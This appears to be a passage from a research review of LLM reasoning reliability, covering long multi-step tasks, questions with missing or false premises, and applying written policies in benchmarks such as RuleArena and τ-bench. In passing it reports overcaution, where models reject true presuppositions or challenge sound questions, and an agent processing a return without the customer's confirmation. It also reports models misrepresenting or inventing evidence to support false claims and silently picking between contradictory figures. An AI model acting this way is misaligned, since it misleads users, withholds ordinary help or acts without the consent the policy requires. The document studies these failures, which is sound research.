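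Their explanation is that a model should attend to only a few tokens at each step, but also picks up a little noise from the many similar tokens around them. The noise adds up over a long text, and the model makes a mistake when the total crosses a threshold. Under some simplifying assumptions, this gives an accuracy of

$$a = \frac{\gamma\!\left(\tfrac{q}{2},\, \tfrac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{q}{2}\right)},$$

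where $\gamma$ is the incomplete gamma function and $\Gamma$ the complete one, $r$ measures the noise, and $q$ is roughly the number of wrong answers that compete with the right one. With $q = 2$ it reduces to $a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. Compared with independent errors, accuracy stays high for longer and then falls faster. If both curves pass through 50% at 100 steps, this one gives 94% at 50 steps and 16% at 200, while independent errors give 71% and 25%.

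The formula fitted nearly all the tasks well. The clear exception was ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with length. Its accuracy followed the formula once the prompt prescribed a method, so Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been using different methods for different lengths. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many smooth declines, so the fit doesn't prove that noise is the cause. But the noise explanation also led them to have Gemini 2.5 Flash write numbers as polynomials, so that 7869 became $7x^3 + 8x^2 + 6x + 9$ and each digit was labelled with its place. Flash then did better on long multiplications than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

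### One move at a time, with a vote

A system built around a model can carry out many more steps without an error than the model can alone. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. In each call, they gave the model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it had to return only the next move and the resulting position.

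For every move, the system collected answers until one of them was ahead of all the others by three votes. It discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because in trials such answers were wrong more often. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), then the right answer wins by a margin of $k$ votes with probability

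$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}.$$

If each answer has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance of making a million correct moves without voting is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical.

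These figures assume that the votes are independent. Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two answers were both wrong on more moves than chance would produce, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers reduced these shared errors, and the final solution had none.

The formula also shows when voting reduces accuracy. If a model gets a particular step right only 40% of the time, voting with a margin of three lowers its chance to 23%, because the wrong answer usually wins. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, March 2026) found such steps in Checker Jumping. The study supplied the strategy and tested o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, along with two open reasoning models.

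Asking for one move per call generally worked better than asking for the whole solution at once. But the errors were concentrated on a few moves, which differed between models. On the larger puzzles, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got these moves wrong more than half the time. On the moves it most often got wrong, o4-mini chose a legal move and then miscopied the board, typically leaving out one checker from a long row of red ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker. The next call received only the faulty board, so the model could not detect the mistake.

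This looks much like the problem with many similar tokens that Raju and Netrapalli describe. Pushkin and Abbé suggest giving every checker its own number, as the disks have in the Tower of Hanoi, but they didn't test this idea.

They did test letting the model look ahead. Their system first asks for the next move several times and accepts it if all the answers agree. If they don't, the model plays out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before. The system discards any attempt that contradicts a move already made, then takes a vote among the remaining attempts on the current move. When the model gets a step wrong in isolation, it often gets the same step right in the middle of a longer sequence.

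With isolated steps, o4-mini failed on puzzles with more than 11 checkers a side, even with voting. With lookahead, it solved 56% of its attempts with 12 a side and 76% with 13, a puzzle that takes 195 moves. GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17 a side. With lookahead, a solution with 13 a side used about 7 million tokens on average (roughly 36,000 per move), compared with 1.5 million for voting on isolated steps.

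### What the system contributes

The whole system produced the million correct moves. At one error in a thousand moves, GPT-4.1 mini alone would have an even chance of making about 700 moves without an error, and would probably get less far in one long response, where accuracy tends to decline. People supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. An ordinary program passed on the position, counted the votes and discarded suspicious answers. The result shows that a model can contribute to a long task without being able to carry out a long series of steps reliably by itself, provided that someone can divide the task in this way.

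That condition is easy to meet for puzzles with a known solution. Meyerson and colleagues treat finding the right way to divide other tasks as an open problem. Their system and LEAD both compare the model's answers only with one another, which helps when errors are random but fails when they are systematic. Neither checks a move against the rules of the puzzle, which a few lines of code could do.

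Each of the 300 invoices can be checked separately, and a vote would catch most random misreadings of a price. But if the model regularly misinterprets a column in the price list, the wrong price will win the vote. A program that looks up the price, or a person who checks a sample of the results, is more likely to find that error.

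## Missing, false and contradictory premises

Carrying out every step correctly doesn't help if the premises are faulty. The price list for those 300 invoices may leave out an item, give it the wrong price, or list it twice at different prices. A model then has to notice the problem and tell the user.

### What a good response looks like

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of questions that have no definite answer, includes the question "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the question leaves out. A good response asks for the weight or gives a conditional answer (5 milligrams for each kilogram she weighs). *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) counts both as useful, along with abstaining (declining to give a definite answer). Abstaining makes most sense when nobody can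 supply the missing fact.

A premise can also be false. Suppose a user asks for further evidence that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile, when it is to the west. The question contains a false presupposition, an untrue claim that the speaker takes for granted as common knowledge. *CREPE* (2022) points out that such a question has no direct answer. A good response corrects the location and then helps with whatever the user wanted to know about the Sphinx.

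In other cases, two premises contradict each other. In one problem, a small library has 50 books, of which half are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish, but another premise puts the German share at 20%. A good response points out the conflict and gives both answers, which are 20 Spanish books if 10% are in German and 15 if 20% are.

The word "assume" changes what the user is asking for. If the prompt says "Assume that the Sphinx is east of the Nile" and asks whether a visitor from the west bank has to cross the river, the answer is yes, because the user has marked the premise as a hypothesis. Similarly, assuming a weight for the dog turns the dosage question into simple arithmetic.

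But the word "assume" can't fix contradictory premises. The two figures for the German books can't both be true, so by the definition of validity, the premises entail every conclusion, including that all 50 books are Spanish and that none are. The only useful conclusion is that at least one premise is false, as in a proof by contradiction.

### Questions with something missing

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define a missing premise by counting answers. Let $\mathcal{F}(P,Q)$ be the set of answers to question $Q$ that the premises $P$ entail. Removing the premise $P_i$ creates a missing-premise problem if

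$$|\mathcal{F}(P,Q)| = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad |\mathcal{F}(P\setminus\{P_i\},\,Q)| \neq 1.$$

They made such questions in three ways. A program wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" For another 300 questions, they attached the question from one elementary word problem to the story from another, so that a story about Paco's cookies ends by asking how many pencils someone has. They also removed a necessary premise from 582 school mathematics problems and 58 competition problems. These are some results for the school problems:

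| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number removed | Pointed out the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Qwen 32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models typically wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, and most of them pointed out the omission less often than the models without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens in response to the question "What is the value of a?" and answered 2. Long reasoning doesn't always make models worse at pointing out missing information, since o1 did slightly better on the school problems than any of the models without reasoning.

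Fan and colleagues then searched the written reasoning of four open reasoning models for doubt that the question was solvable. On the school problems, 83% to 100% of the responses contained such doubt, and it first appeared within the first four steps on average. For DeepSeek-R1, 95.5% of responses contained doubt, but only 16.5% of answers pointed out the missing premise.

Counting any expression of doubt is a lenient standard, though, because reasoning models often second-guess themselves, and these rates cover only the defective problems, so they don't show how often models doubt sound ones. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, they caught more unanswerable questions but also flagged more answerable ones. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) used a stricter standard, counting only reasoning that explicitly stated what was wrong with the question. Qwen3-4B,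 a small model, met this standard for nearly four in five of 404 unanswerable questions, but still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases.

### The effect of training

AbstentionBench compares models with and without reasoning more fairly, because it tests two reasoning models against the ordinary models they were built from. Training for reasoning reduced the rate at which the models abstained on unanswerable questions by an average of 24%. The rate also fell in mathematics and science, the focus of such training. When Kirichenko and colleagues let one of the models, s1.1, reason for longer, it got more answerable questions right but abstained no more often, and on some questions less often. Results for o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

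Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward is the cause. If every training problem has an answer and only that answer earns a reward, a model never benefits from replying that there isn't one. Fan and colleagues think a more important cause is training that doesn't limit the length of the reasoning. When they trained a small model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, it picked up the habit, writing longer responses to school problems and pointing out missing numbers less often.

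Training can also reduce the problem. In the AbstentionOPSD experiment, ten training updates cut the rate at which Qwen3-4B answered a question despite having identified its defect, from 42.7% to 4.5%. Such training doesn't have to harm ordinary problem-solving. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), a Qwen3 model's pass@8 on hard mathematics rose slightly, from 86.4% to 86.9%, after training on questions with missing premises. But the weakness was still common in September 2026, when *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* found that seven reasoning models tended to abstain less reliably than their ordinary counterparts.

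### Medical questions without a correct option

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested whether models would choose a wrong answer when no right one was available. "Premature closure" is doctors' term for settling on a diagnosis before they have enough information. The researchers took 990 multiple-choice questions from two medical collections, MedQA and AfriMed-QA, and removed the correct option from half of them. One prompt let the models abstain, and a second required them to abstain unless they were highly confident that an option was clearly correct. The table shows how often each model chose an option on the MedQA questions that had no correct one.

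| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to abstain if unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

Results on AfriMed-QA were similar, ranging from 53% to 82% with the ordinary prompt. The stricter prompt lowered accuracy on the intact questions by an average of only 1 percentage point for all the models except Grok 3. Grok 3 improved most on the altered questions but lost more accuracy on the intact ones, so part of its improvement came from abstaining more in general.

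These rates may overstate the problem a little. Medical exams often ask for the best available option, so when the correct one is removed, the next best may still be a reasonable answer. This doesn't excuse most of the errors, because the prompt explicitly allowed abstaining.

Handler and colleagues also tested 861 open-ended health questions. When a question lacked necessary details but contained no sign of danger, the models answered without asking for more information 73% to 96% of the time. When the situation might be urgent, they failed to respond with appropriate caution 5% to 36% of the time. The researchers conclude that models respond to signs of danger more readily than to missing information. However, a model had to ask for clarification to pass in the first group and recommend urgent care to pass in the second, and recommending care may simply be a more familiar response.

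### Contradictions and planted errors

The library problem comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, who planted four types of error in mathematics problems:

- a premise that contradicts another premise, as in the library
- a statement that contradicts what follows from several premises together
- a mistake in a half-finished solution that the model has to complete
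- a mistake in a finished solution, followed by a question about something else

Researchers wrote 1,200 problems and gave each to 15 models in three versions: without a planted error, with the error, and with the error plus an instruction to check the premises for errors. To get credit, a model had to identify the error and explain it.

| Model | Objected unprompted | Objected when told to check |
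|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

The request to check made a large difference to every model, and raised o4-mini's rate from the lowest of the 15 models to one of the highest. So in most cases where the models failed without the request, they were able to find the error. The request also shortened some of the reasoning. On the easiest problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 956 tokens for a sound version, 2,590 for a flawed one, and 1,014 for a flawed one when asked to check.

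One of DeepSeek-R1's responses shows what can happen without that instruction. In the problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a skein of yarn, her grandmother uses half, and a skein is 364 yards long. The planted statement says that Mariah used 182 yards, although a quarter of 364 is 91. The model identified the conflict, reconsidered it repeatedly, and considered a misprint, much as other models did with the infertile rabbits. It then used the 182 yards and gave a total of 364 without mentioning the conflict, so a user could not tell that the answer depended on a choice between two figures.

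Models caught direct contradictions most often and mistakes in half-finished solutions least often. The low rates for mistakes in solutions are less worrying when the user asks about something else, since a person might also answer the question without mentioning the mistake. Li and colleagues didn't test the instruction to check for errors on sound problems, so their results don't show whether it causes false alarms.

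### Questions with built-in false assumptions

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested whether reasoning helps models correct false claims about the world. They turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions with five levels of presupposition. For the false claim that the Sphinx is east of the Nile, the mildest question asks the model to verify whether the claim is true. The next two increasingly take the claim for granted. The fourth asks for help writing an article that confirms it, and the fifth demands a comprehensive report confirming it.

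Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. These failures include responses that neither accepted nor rejected a claim. The table shows how often some of the models rejected false claims at the two extremes.

| Model | Reasoning | Neutral question | Demand for a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | off | 72.7% | 15.5% |
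| GPT-OSS-20B | medium | 78.8% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | off | 82.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | on | 84.0% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | minimal | 79.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | medium | 79.2% | 63.3% |

The models often accepted false claims that they had the knowledge to reject. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning rejected 84% of the false claims when asked neutrally, so it must have had the relevant knowledge for many of those it accepted in a report. Reasoning helped more with the demands than with the neutral questions, but it closed only part of the gap between them.

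Some of the apparent improvement comes from a model becoming less likely to accept any claim, true or false. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B rejected more false claims (67%, up from 55%) but confirmed fewer true ones (70%, down from 77%). Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which two reasoning models supported a false claim. The reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of them. The models selectively presented or misrepresented evidence in 43%. They invented evidence in about 12%, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report.

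The wording of a task can suppress corrections even more strongly. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, presented 300 false statements to eight models, first alone and then inside routine work requests. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the statements when they appeared alone and 10% when they appeared inside requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99% and 68%. The requests also discouraged unsolicited comments, so a model that didn't correct a statement was partly following instructions. Each statement could appear in up to ten requests, and the study appears to count it as uncorrected if the model missed it in any of them, so the correction rate for a typical request would be higher than these figures.

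### Trusting premises and questioning them

A model that questions every premise won't be misled by false ones, but it also won't accept, even for the sake of argument, that all whales are fish, so it can't work out that they would have gills. A test made up entirely of defective questions rewards such a model. BullshitBench, for example, consists of 100 nonsense questions about subjects such as finance and medicine. Arena reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models challenged them far more often than models from other companies. That is a real difference in behaviour, but the test doesn't measure how often models wrongly challenge sound questions.

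Several studies measure missed errors and false alarms together. Handler and colleagues did so with their intact questions, and Kirichenko and colleagues by including answerable questions. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on sound and flawed requests for recommendations. A flawed request might ask for a large-print book when the catalogue doesn't list print sizes. On 400 matched pairs, the models objected to 49% of the flawed requests and only 0.55% of the sound ones, so they objected far too rarely. They did worst when a request left out a preference, detecting only 10% of these cases. But recommending one of several suitable books is a normal response to a vague request, so this figure probably exaggerates the failure.

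Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that attempts to make models more critical can easily go too far. In almost all their settings, methods that caught more false presuppositions also rejected more true ones. Asked to check presuppositions from questions about cancer without reasoning or outside sources, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false ones but also 67% of the true ones. With reasoning, those figures rose to 98% and 78%.

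False presuppositions are also fairly rare. Wang and colleagues found them in about 13 of 100 real questions to chatbots. If 13 in every 100 presuppositions were false, a checker with Gemini's error rates without reasoning would reject about 12 of them along with 58 true ones, so roughly five in six of its rejections would be mistaken. Questions about cancer may contain more false presuppositions, in which case a somewhat smaller share of the rejections would be mistaken. When Wang and colleagues weighted their results by the 13% estimate, simply answering the question worked best of all the methods they tried.

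The same trade-off appears when a model has to decide what a missing record means. In *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), encouraging models to abstain made them less likely to draw an unjustified negative conclusion, but more likely to answer "unknown" when the records were complete and the answer was no. Belardinelli and colleagues count a related error, asking for more information when the rules already require a refusal. In their test, a program that ignored the rule about missing facts got 90% of the answers right overall, but it got none of the main scenarios right under all three versions of that rule.

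These studies measure false alarms on premises that are true or complete. They don't show whether a model that corrects a false claim will also reason from it as a hypothesis. A test of that would have to use the same false premise twice, once in a request for a report on where the Sphinx is and once after the word "assume", and give credit only if the model corrects the premise in the report and accepts it after "assume".

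Separate tests suggest that at least one model is much better at accepting hypotheses than at correcting false claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost no errors on the syllogisms where logic and belief conflicted. But with reasoning on, it failed to challenge 27% of the false claims in Sathyanathan and colleagues' test, and 39% when the user demanded a report.

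## Applying written laws and policies to cases

Even when the premises in a prompt are true and complete, applying a written policy to someone's case takes several kinds of step. Suppose an airline gives its assistant these baggage rules:

1. The first checked bag costs $40 and the second costs $60.
2. A bag over 23 kilograms costs $100 extra.
3. A bag whose length, width and height add up to more than 158 centimetres costs $150 extra.
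4. When both extra fees apply to a bag, the passenger pays only the higher one.
5. Gold members check their first bag free.
6. Rule 5 does not apply to Basic tickets.
7. Staff must get the passenger's consent to the total before charging a card.

Ines is a Gold member with a Basic ticket and two bags. Her first bag weighs 18 kilograms and is well within the size limit. Her second weighs 27 kilograms and measures 80 by 50 by 40 centimetres. She owes $250, and each step towards that answer allows a different mistake:

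| Step | Correct result | Possible mistake | Total after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the rules that apply | Rule 4 limits the extra fees. | Overlook rule 4 and charge both fees. | $350 |
| Match facts to conditions | The second bag measures 170 cm, so it is oversize as well as overweight. | Compare only the longest side with 158 cm. | $200 |
| Handle exceptions and precedence | Rule 6 overrides rule 5, so Ines pays for her first bag. | Give her the first bag free. | $210 |
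| Calculate | 40 + 60 + 150 = 250 | Add wrongly. | $240, for example |
| Decide | Quote $250 and ask for her consent. | Charge her card immediately. | $250, in breach of rule 7 |

A model can also reach the right total by luck. If it overlooks both rule 5 and rule 6, it still gets $250, but it will overcharge the next Gold member with a Standard ticket.

### Tax law and invented statutes

Much of the early work on this kind of reasoning used tax law. SARA, a dataset from 2020, contains nine sections of the US tax code and 376 short cases about taxpayers. The task in 100 of the cases is to calculate how much tax someone owes, and in the other 276 it is to decide whether a claim about the taxpayer is correct. The material is worded to avoid ambiguity. SARA also includes a translation of the material into Prolog, a logic programming language, and the resulting program answers every case correctly.

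Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, tried ten ways of prompting GPT-3 on 100 of the yes-or-no cases. With the best one, GPT-3 got 71% right, while always giving the same answer would have got 50% right.

These scores are hard to interpret because the tax code is widely available online, so GPT-3 may have memorized parts of it. When the researchers showed it the text of SARA's nine sections, it correctly identified eight. But in one case where the prompt didn't include the statute, it attributed a rule about brothers and sisters to a subparagraph that covers children. Recall may therefore have helped with some answers and spoiled others.

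To rule out recall, Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote a program that invents statutes. One of them has these definitions:

- Section 1001(a): "rolang" means any soultratessly or any parkinse.
- Section 1001(b): "soultratessly" means any oxideney or any chastiles.
- Section 1001(c): "parkinse" means any portle or any frestes.

GPT-3 was asked whether section 1001(b) of a made-up statute applies to Alexis, who is a portle. It answered that the section does apply, but portles come under section 1001(c). On statutes of this size, GPT-3 was right 78% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Nearly all its errors were of this type. Rewriting the statutes as plain numbered sentences made almost no difference overall, so the legal layout wasn't the problem.

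Some of GPT-3's errors may have come from misunderstanding what it means for a section to "apply" to someone. When the prompt included two worked examples, GPT-3 got every problem of this size right, and 81% of those with the largest statutes. But the examples show both what "apply" means and how to check whether a section applies, so we can't tell from the improvement whether GPT-3 had misread the question or failed at inference.

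### Overlooked rules and misapplied rules

Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *RuleArena*, moved on to longer and messier rules. They collected 95 rules from American Airlines' baggage fees, US income tax and the agreements that govern player transactions in the NBA, the American basketball league. They then wrote 816 problems at three levels of difficulty. These are the percentages that two models got right without a worked example:

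| | GPT-4o, easiest | GPT-4o, hardest | o1-preview, easiest | o1-preview, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fees | 2 | 0 | 54 | 21 |
| Income tax | 42 | 0 | 72 | 19 |
| Basketball transactions | 40 | 24 | 44 | 24 |

Both models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The breakdown of errors is more useful. On the easiest airline problems, GPT-4o used only 62% of the relevant rules. Models mostly overlooked rules that apply only under certain conditions, such as the fee for an oversize bag. They also made the first mistake in Ines's table. For example, one model charged $230 for a bag that was both overweight ($200) and oversize ($30), although the airline charges only the higher fee.

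On the easiest tax problems, GPT-4o used every relevant rule and applied 96.5% of them correctly, but got only 42% of the final amounts right. A tax return combines many rules, and a single error can change the total.

Zhou and colleagues report that no model ever used an irrelevant rule in the airline and tax problems. This may be partly because they had GPT-4o copy each solution into a form based on the correct calculation, and such a form may have no place for an irrelevant rule. In the basketball problems, where GPT-4o checked each solution against a list of all the rules, about a quarter of the rules that o1-preview used were irrelevant. Many basketball rules are also easier to confuse because they closely resemble rules for slightly different situations.

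A newer test, *RuleWeaver*, makes the relevant rules harder to find. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) took simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries and made them more complicated in five rounds, for example by adding conditions or exceptions. Each of the 96 questions describes a situation to which five of the 200 rules in the prompt are relevant.

Yu and colleagues report three scores. Recall is the share of the five relevant rules that the model cites. Precision is the share of its cited rules that it applies correctly. If a model cites four of the five relevant rules and one irrelevant one, and applies three correctly, its recall is 80% and its precision 60%. The third score awards up to 100 points for the quality of the whole answer. These are results for questions whose five rules came from the same type of source:

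| Model | Recall | Precision | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2% | 74.6% | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7% | 71.3% | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4% | 70.4% | 48.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.9% | 55.1% | 32.5 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest recall of relevant rules among the 11 models, but GPT-5.5's answers were much better, so citing the right rules isn't enough. Across all models, about two-thirds of answers that cited all five relevant rules still misapplied a rule or included an irrelevant one. Models did worst on rules with exceptions, applying them correctly 35% of the time, compared with 43% for rules that conflict with others.

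Removing the 195 irrelevant rules brought a limited improvement. MiniMax-M2.7's answer quality rose from 25.4 to 40.5 when its prompt contained only the five rules it needed.

The final answer counts for only 12 of the 100 points, so GPT-5.5's score of 53.8 doesn't mean that it answered about half the questions correctly. Another 18 points are for matching the reference solution's chain of dependencies between rules. The models earned only 14% of those 18 points on average, and a response that reached the correct answer another way could lose them all. Yu and colleagues also turned reasoning off wherever they could. Reasoning removed most of GPT-5.4's errors on the ordering problems, so these scores may understate what the models can do with reasoning on.

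### Hard cases in four areas of law

The largest of these collections, *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), has 6,232 tasks on federal tax, airline baggage, immigration and state housing law. It includes the tax cases from SARA and the baggage cases from RuleArena, and adds 242 immigration appeals. Dou and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models on a small, hard subset from each area. The models either answered directly or translated the rules and facts into a Prolog program, which a solver then ran.

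| Area | Hard problems | Best score, direct answer | Best score, program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, amount owed | 35 | 41.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 44.4 (o3) |
| Tax, yes or no | 30 | 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 52.7 (Kimi K2) |
| Airline baggage | 80 | 37.8 (o3) | 90.8 (o3) |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 71.5 (GPT-5.1) | 65.9 (GPT-5.1) |
| Housing law | 78 | 32.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 46.8 (GPT-5.1) |

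The scores for tax amounts and baggage fees are percentages of correct answers. The others are macro-F1 scores, which weight performance on the two possible answers equally, so guessing gets roughly 50.

The low scores partly reflect how Dou and colleagues chose the problems. They ran o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice on every task, and a task could enter the hard subset only if at least one of the six resulting programs failed. Reviewers then removed ambiguous cases. The results therefore show where models have trouble, but they are weak evidence of how often models would get an ordinary tax or baggage question wrong.

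This selection also puts GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage against GPT-5.1, because GPT-5.2's failures helped decide which problems counted as hard and GPT-5.1's did not. That makes it harder to interpret GPT-5.1's lead over the newer model in most areas, which Dou and colleagues take as a sign that stronger general reasoning doesn't directly carry over to this kind of task.

All eight models scored far below 50 when they answered the yes-or-no housing questions directly, which is worse than random guessing. Random errors can't explain this, so either the models misread the statutes in the same way or some of the labels are wrong.

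Dou and colleagues tested greater reasoning effort only on tax amounts, where it did not consistently improve performance and sometimes lowered it. With 35 hard problems, each score has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the test could easily miss a moderate benefit. The result is much weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning effort than GPT-5.4's clear gains on the ordering problems.

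The mistakes also differed by area of law. Dou and colleagues classified the errors on problems that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed in every attempt at writing a program. In housing law, at least 93% of the errors came from using the wrong rule. In the airline baggage cases, at least 75% were numerical. For tax amounts, the most common mistake was getting a fact wrong, such as whether a taxpayer files alone or jointly. A calculator might therefore prevent many of the baggage errors but almost none of the housing errors.

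### Correct decisions with incomplete reasons

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use an example in *RGDT-Bench* to show why a test should check a model's reasons as well as its decision. A model may reject a claim because the claimant missed a deadline, overlooking the claimant's valid waiver. If the policy doesn't cover the loss, the rejection is still correct, but the model's reason is wrong.

In one study, six open models produced 86,784 responses to questions about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. A language model extracted the rules, facts and judgements in each response, and a program compared these with a list of what a full justification requires. On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete justifications. The share ranged from 24.8% for Qwen3.5-27B to 76.7% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1.

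"Incomplete" covers much more than reasoning like the missed deadline, because a response fails if it omits any required condition, even when its reasons are enough to settle the case. For example, someone who rejects a claim because the policy doesn't cover it doesn't need to discuss the deadline. When Zhao and colleagues stopped counting failures to combine all the conditions, the average fell only to 35.7%. This looser standard still requires more than a sufficient argument, so the share of correct decisions that rest on bad reasons is probably lower than that.

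When the researchers explicitly asked the models for every condition, rule and piece of evidence, the share of incomplete justifications fell by only 1 to 2 percentage points. So most of the gaps had some cause other than the models not knowing they should be thorough.

Automatic graders rarely detect these gaps. When two answers were both correct, the best of 18 existing evaluators rated the one with a complete justification above the one with an incomplete justification about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small model that Zhao and colleagues trained for this task reached 69%. A company that uses one model to check another's decisions therefore can't count on it to catch poor reasoning behind a correct decision.

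### Customer-service agents over repeated trials

τ-bench tests whether an agent (a model that can look up and change records) follows a policy when talking to a customer. Another language model plays the customer, who may reveal facts gradually, change their mind or ask for things the policy forbids. The original version has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*. A program compares the final database with the correct one, and testers report pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed.

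Its 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added a telecom company whose customers must do some of the steps themselves. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that in each task the agent must either refuse a request or make the right change, so an agent that refuses every request does badly.

Leading models now routinely succeed in more than 80% of single attempts at the shop, airline and telecom tasks, according to Sierra, the company behind the benchmark. At an 80% success rate, pass^4, the chance that a model succeeds in all four attempts at a task, could be anywhere from 41%, if failures are spread evenly across tasks, to 80%, if the model always fails the same tasks.

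A banking version from March 2026 is much harder because the agent also has to find the relevant policies in a large collection of documents. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, succeeded in 25.5% of single attempts and had a pass^4 (the share of tasks completed in all four attempts) of 9.3%. If the tasks had been equally hard and the failures independent, its pass^4 would have been about 0.4%, so it handled some tasks fairly reliably and others hardly ever. Finding the policy was only part of the difficulty, since the best score was only about 40% even when the agents received the relevant documents. Sierra reports that the leading scores have changed since March.

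An agent can fail a task without misapplying a rule. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that agents can also misunderstand the customer, give out wrong information or leave a transaction unfinished.

An agent can also pass a task while breaking policy. In an example from *CXBench* (2026), an agent processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, but the database still ends up correct. *CXBench* therefore scores the process separately from the outcome.

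Comparisons with older scores need care because the tasks have changed. The current release includes more than 75 corrections to the shop and airline tasks, according to *MAD-OPD* (2026). In December 2025, a Princeton leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, withdrew one agent's results because the agent's worked examples included test questions.

### Safety policies read at the time of use

Online platforms also apply written policies when they decide which posts to remove. They usually train a classifier on thousands of labelled posts, which builds the policy into the classifier. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open reasoning models, gpt-oss-safeguard, that instead read the policy in the prompt and label content according to it, so a platform can change its policy by editing the text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach when a platform has too few examples to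 train a good classifier, or when good, explainable labels matter more than speed.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model labelled the text correctly under every policy.

| Model | All policies right |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
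| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |

gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was trained from gpt-oss-120b, so its higher score shows that the training helped a good deal. The score of 46.3% is the share of prompts for which the model applied every policy correctly, so its accuracy on individual policies could be much higher. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies in each prompt, but if errors are independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy with five policies per prompt, and about 93% with ten.

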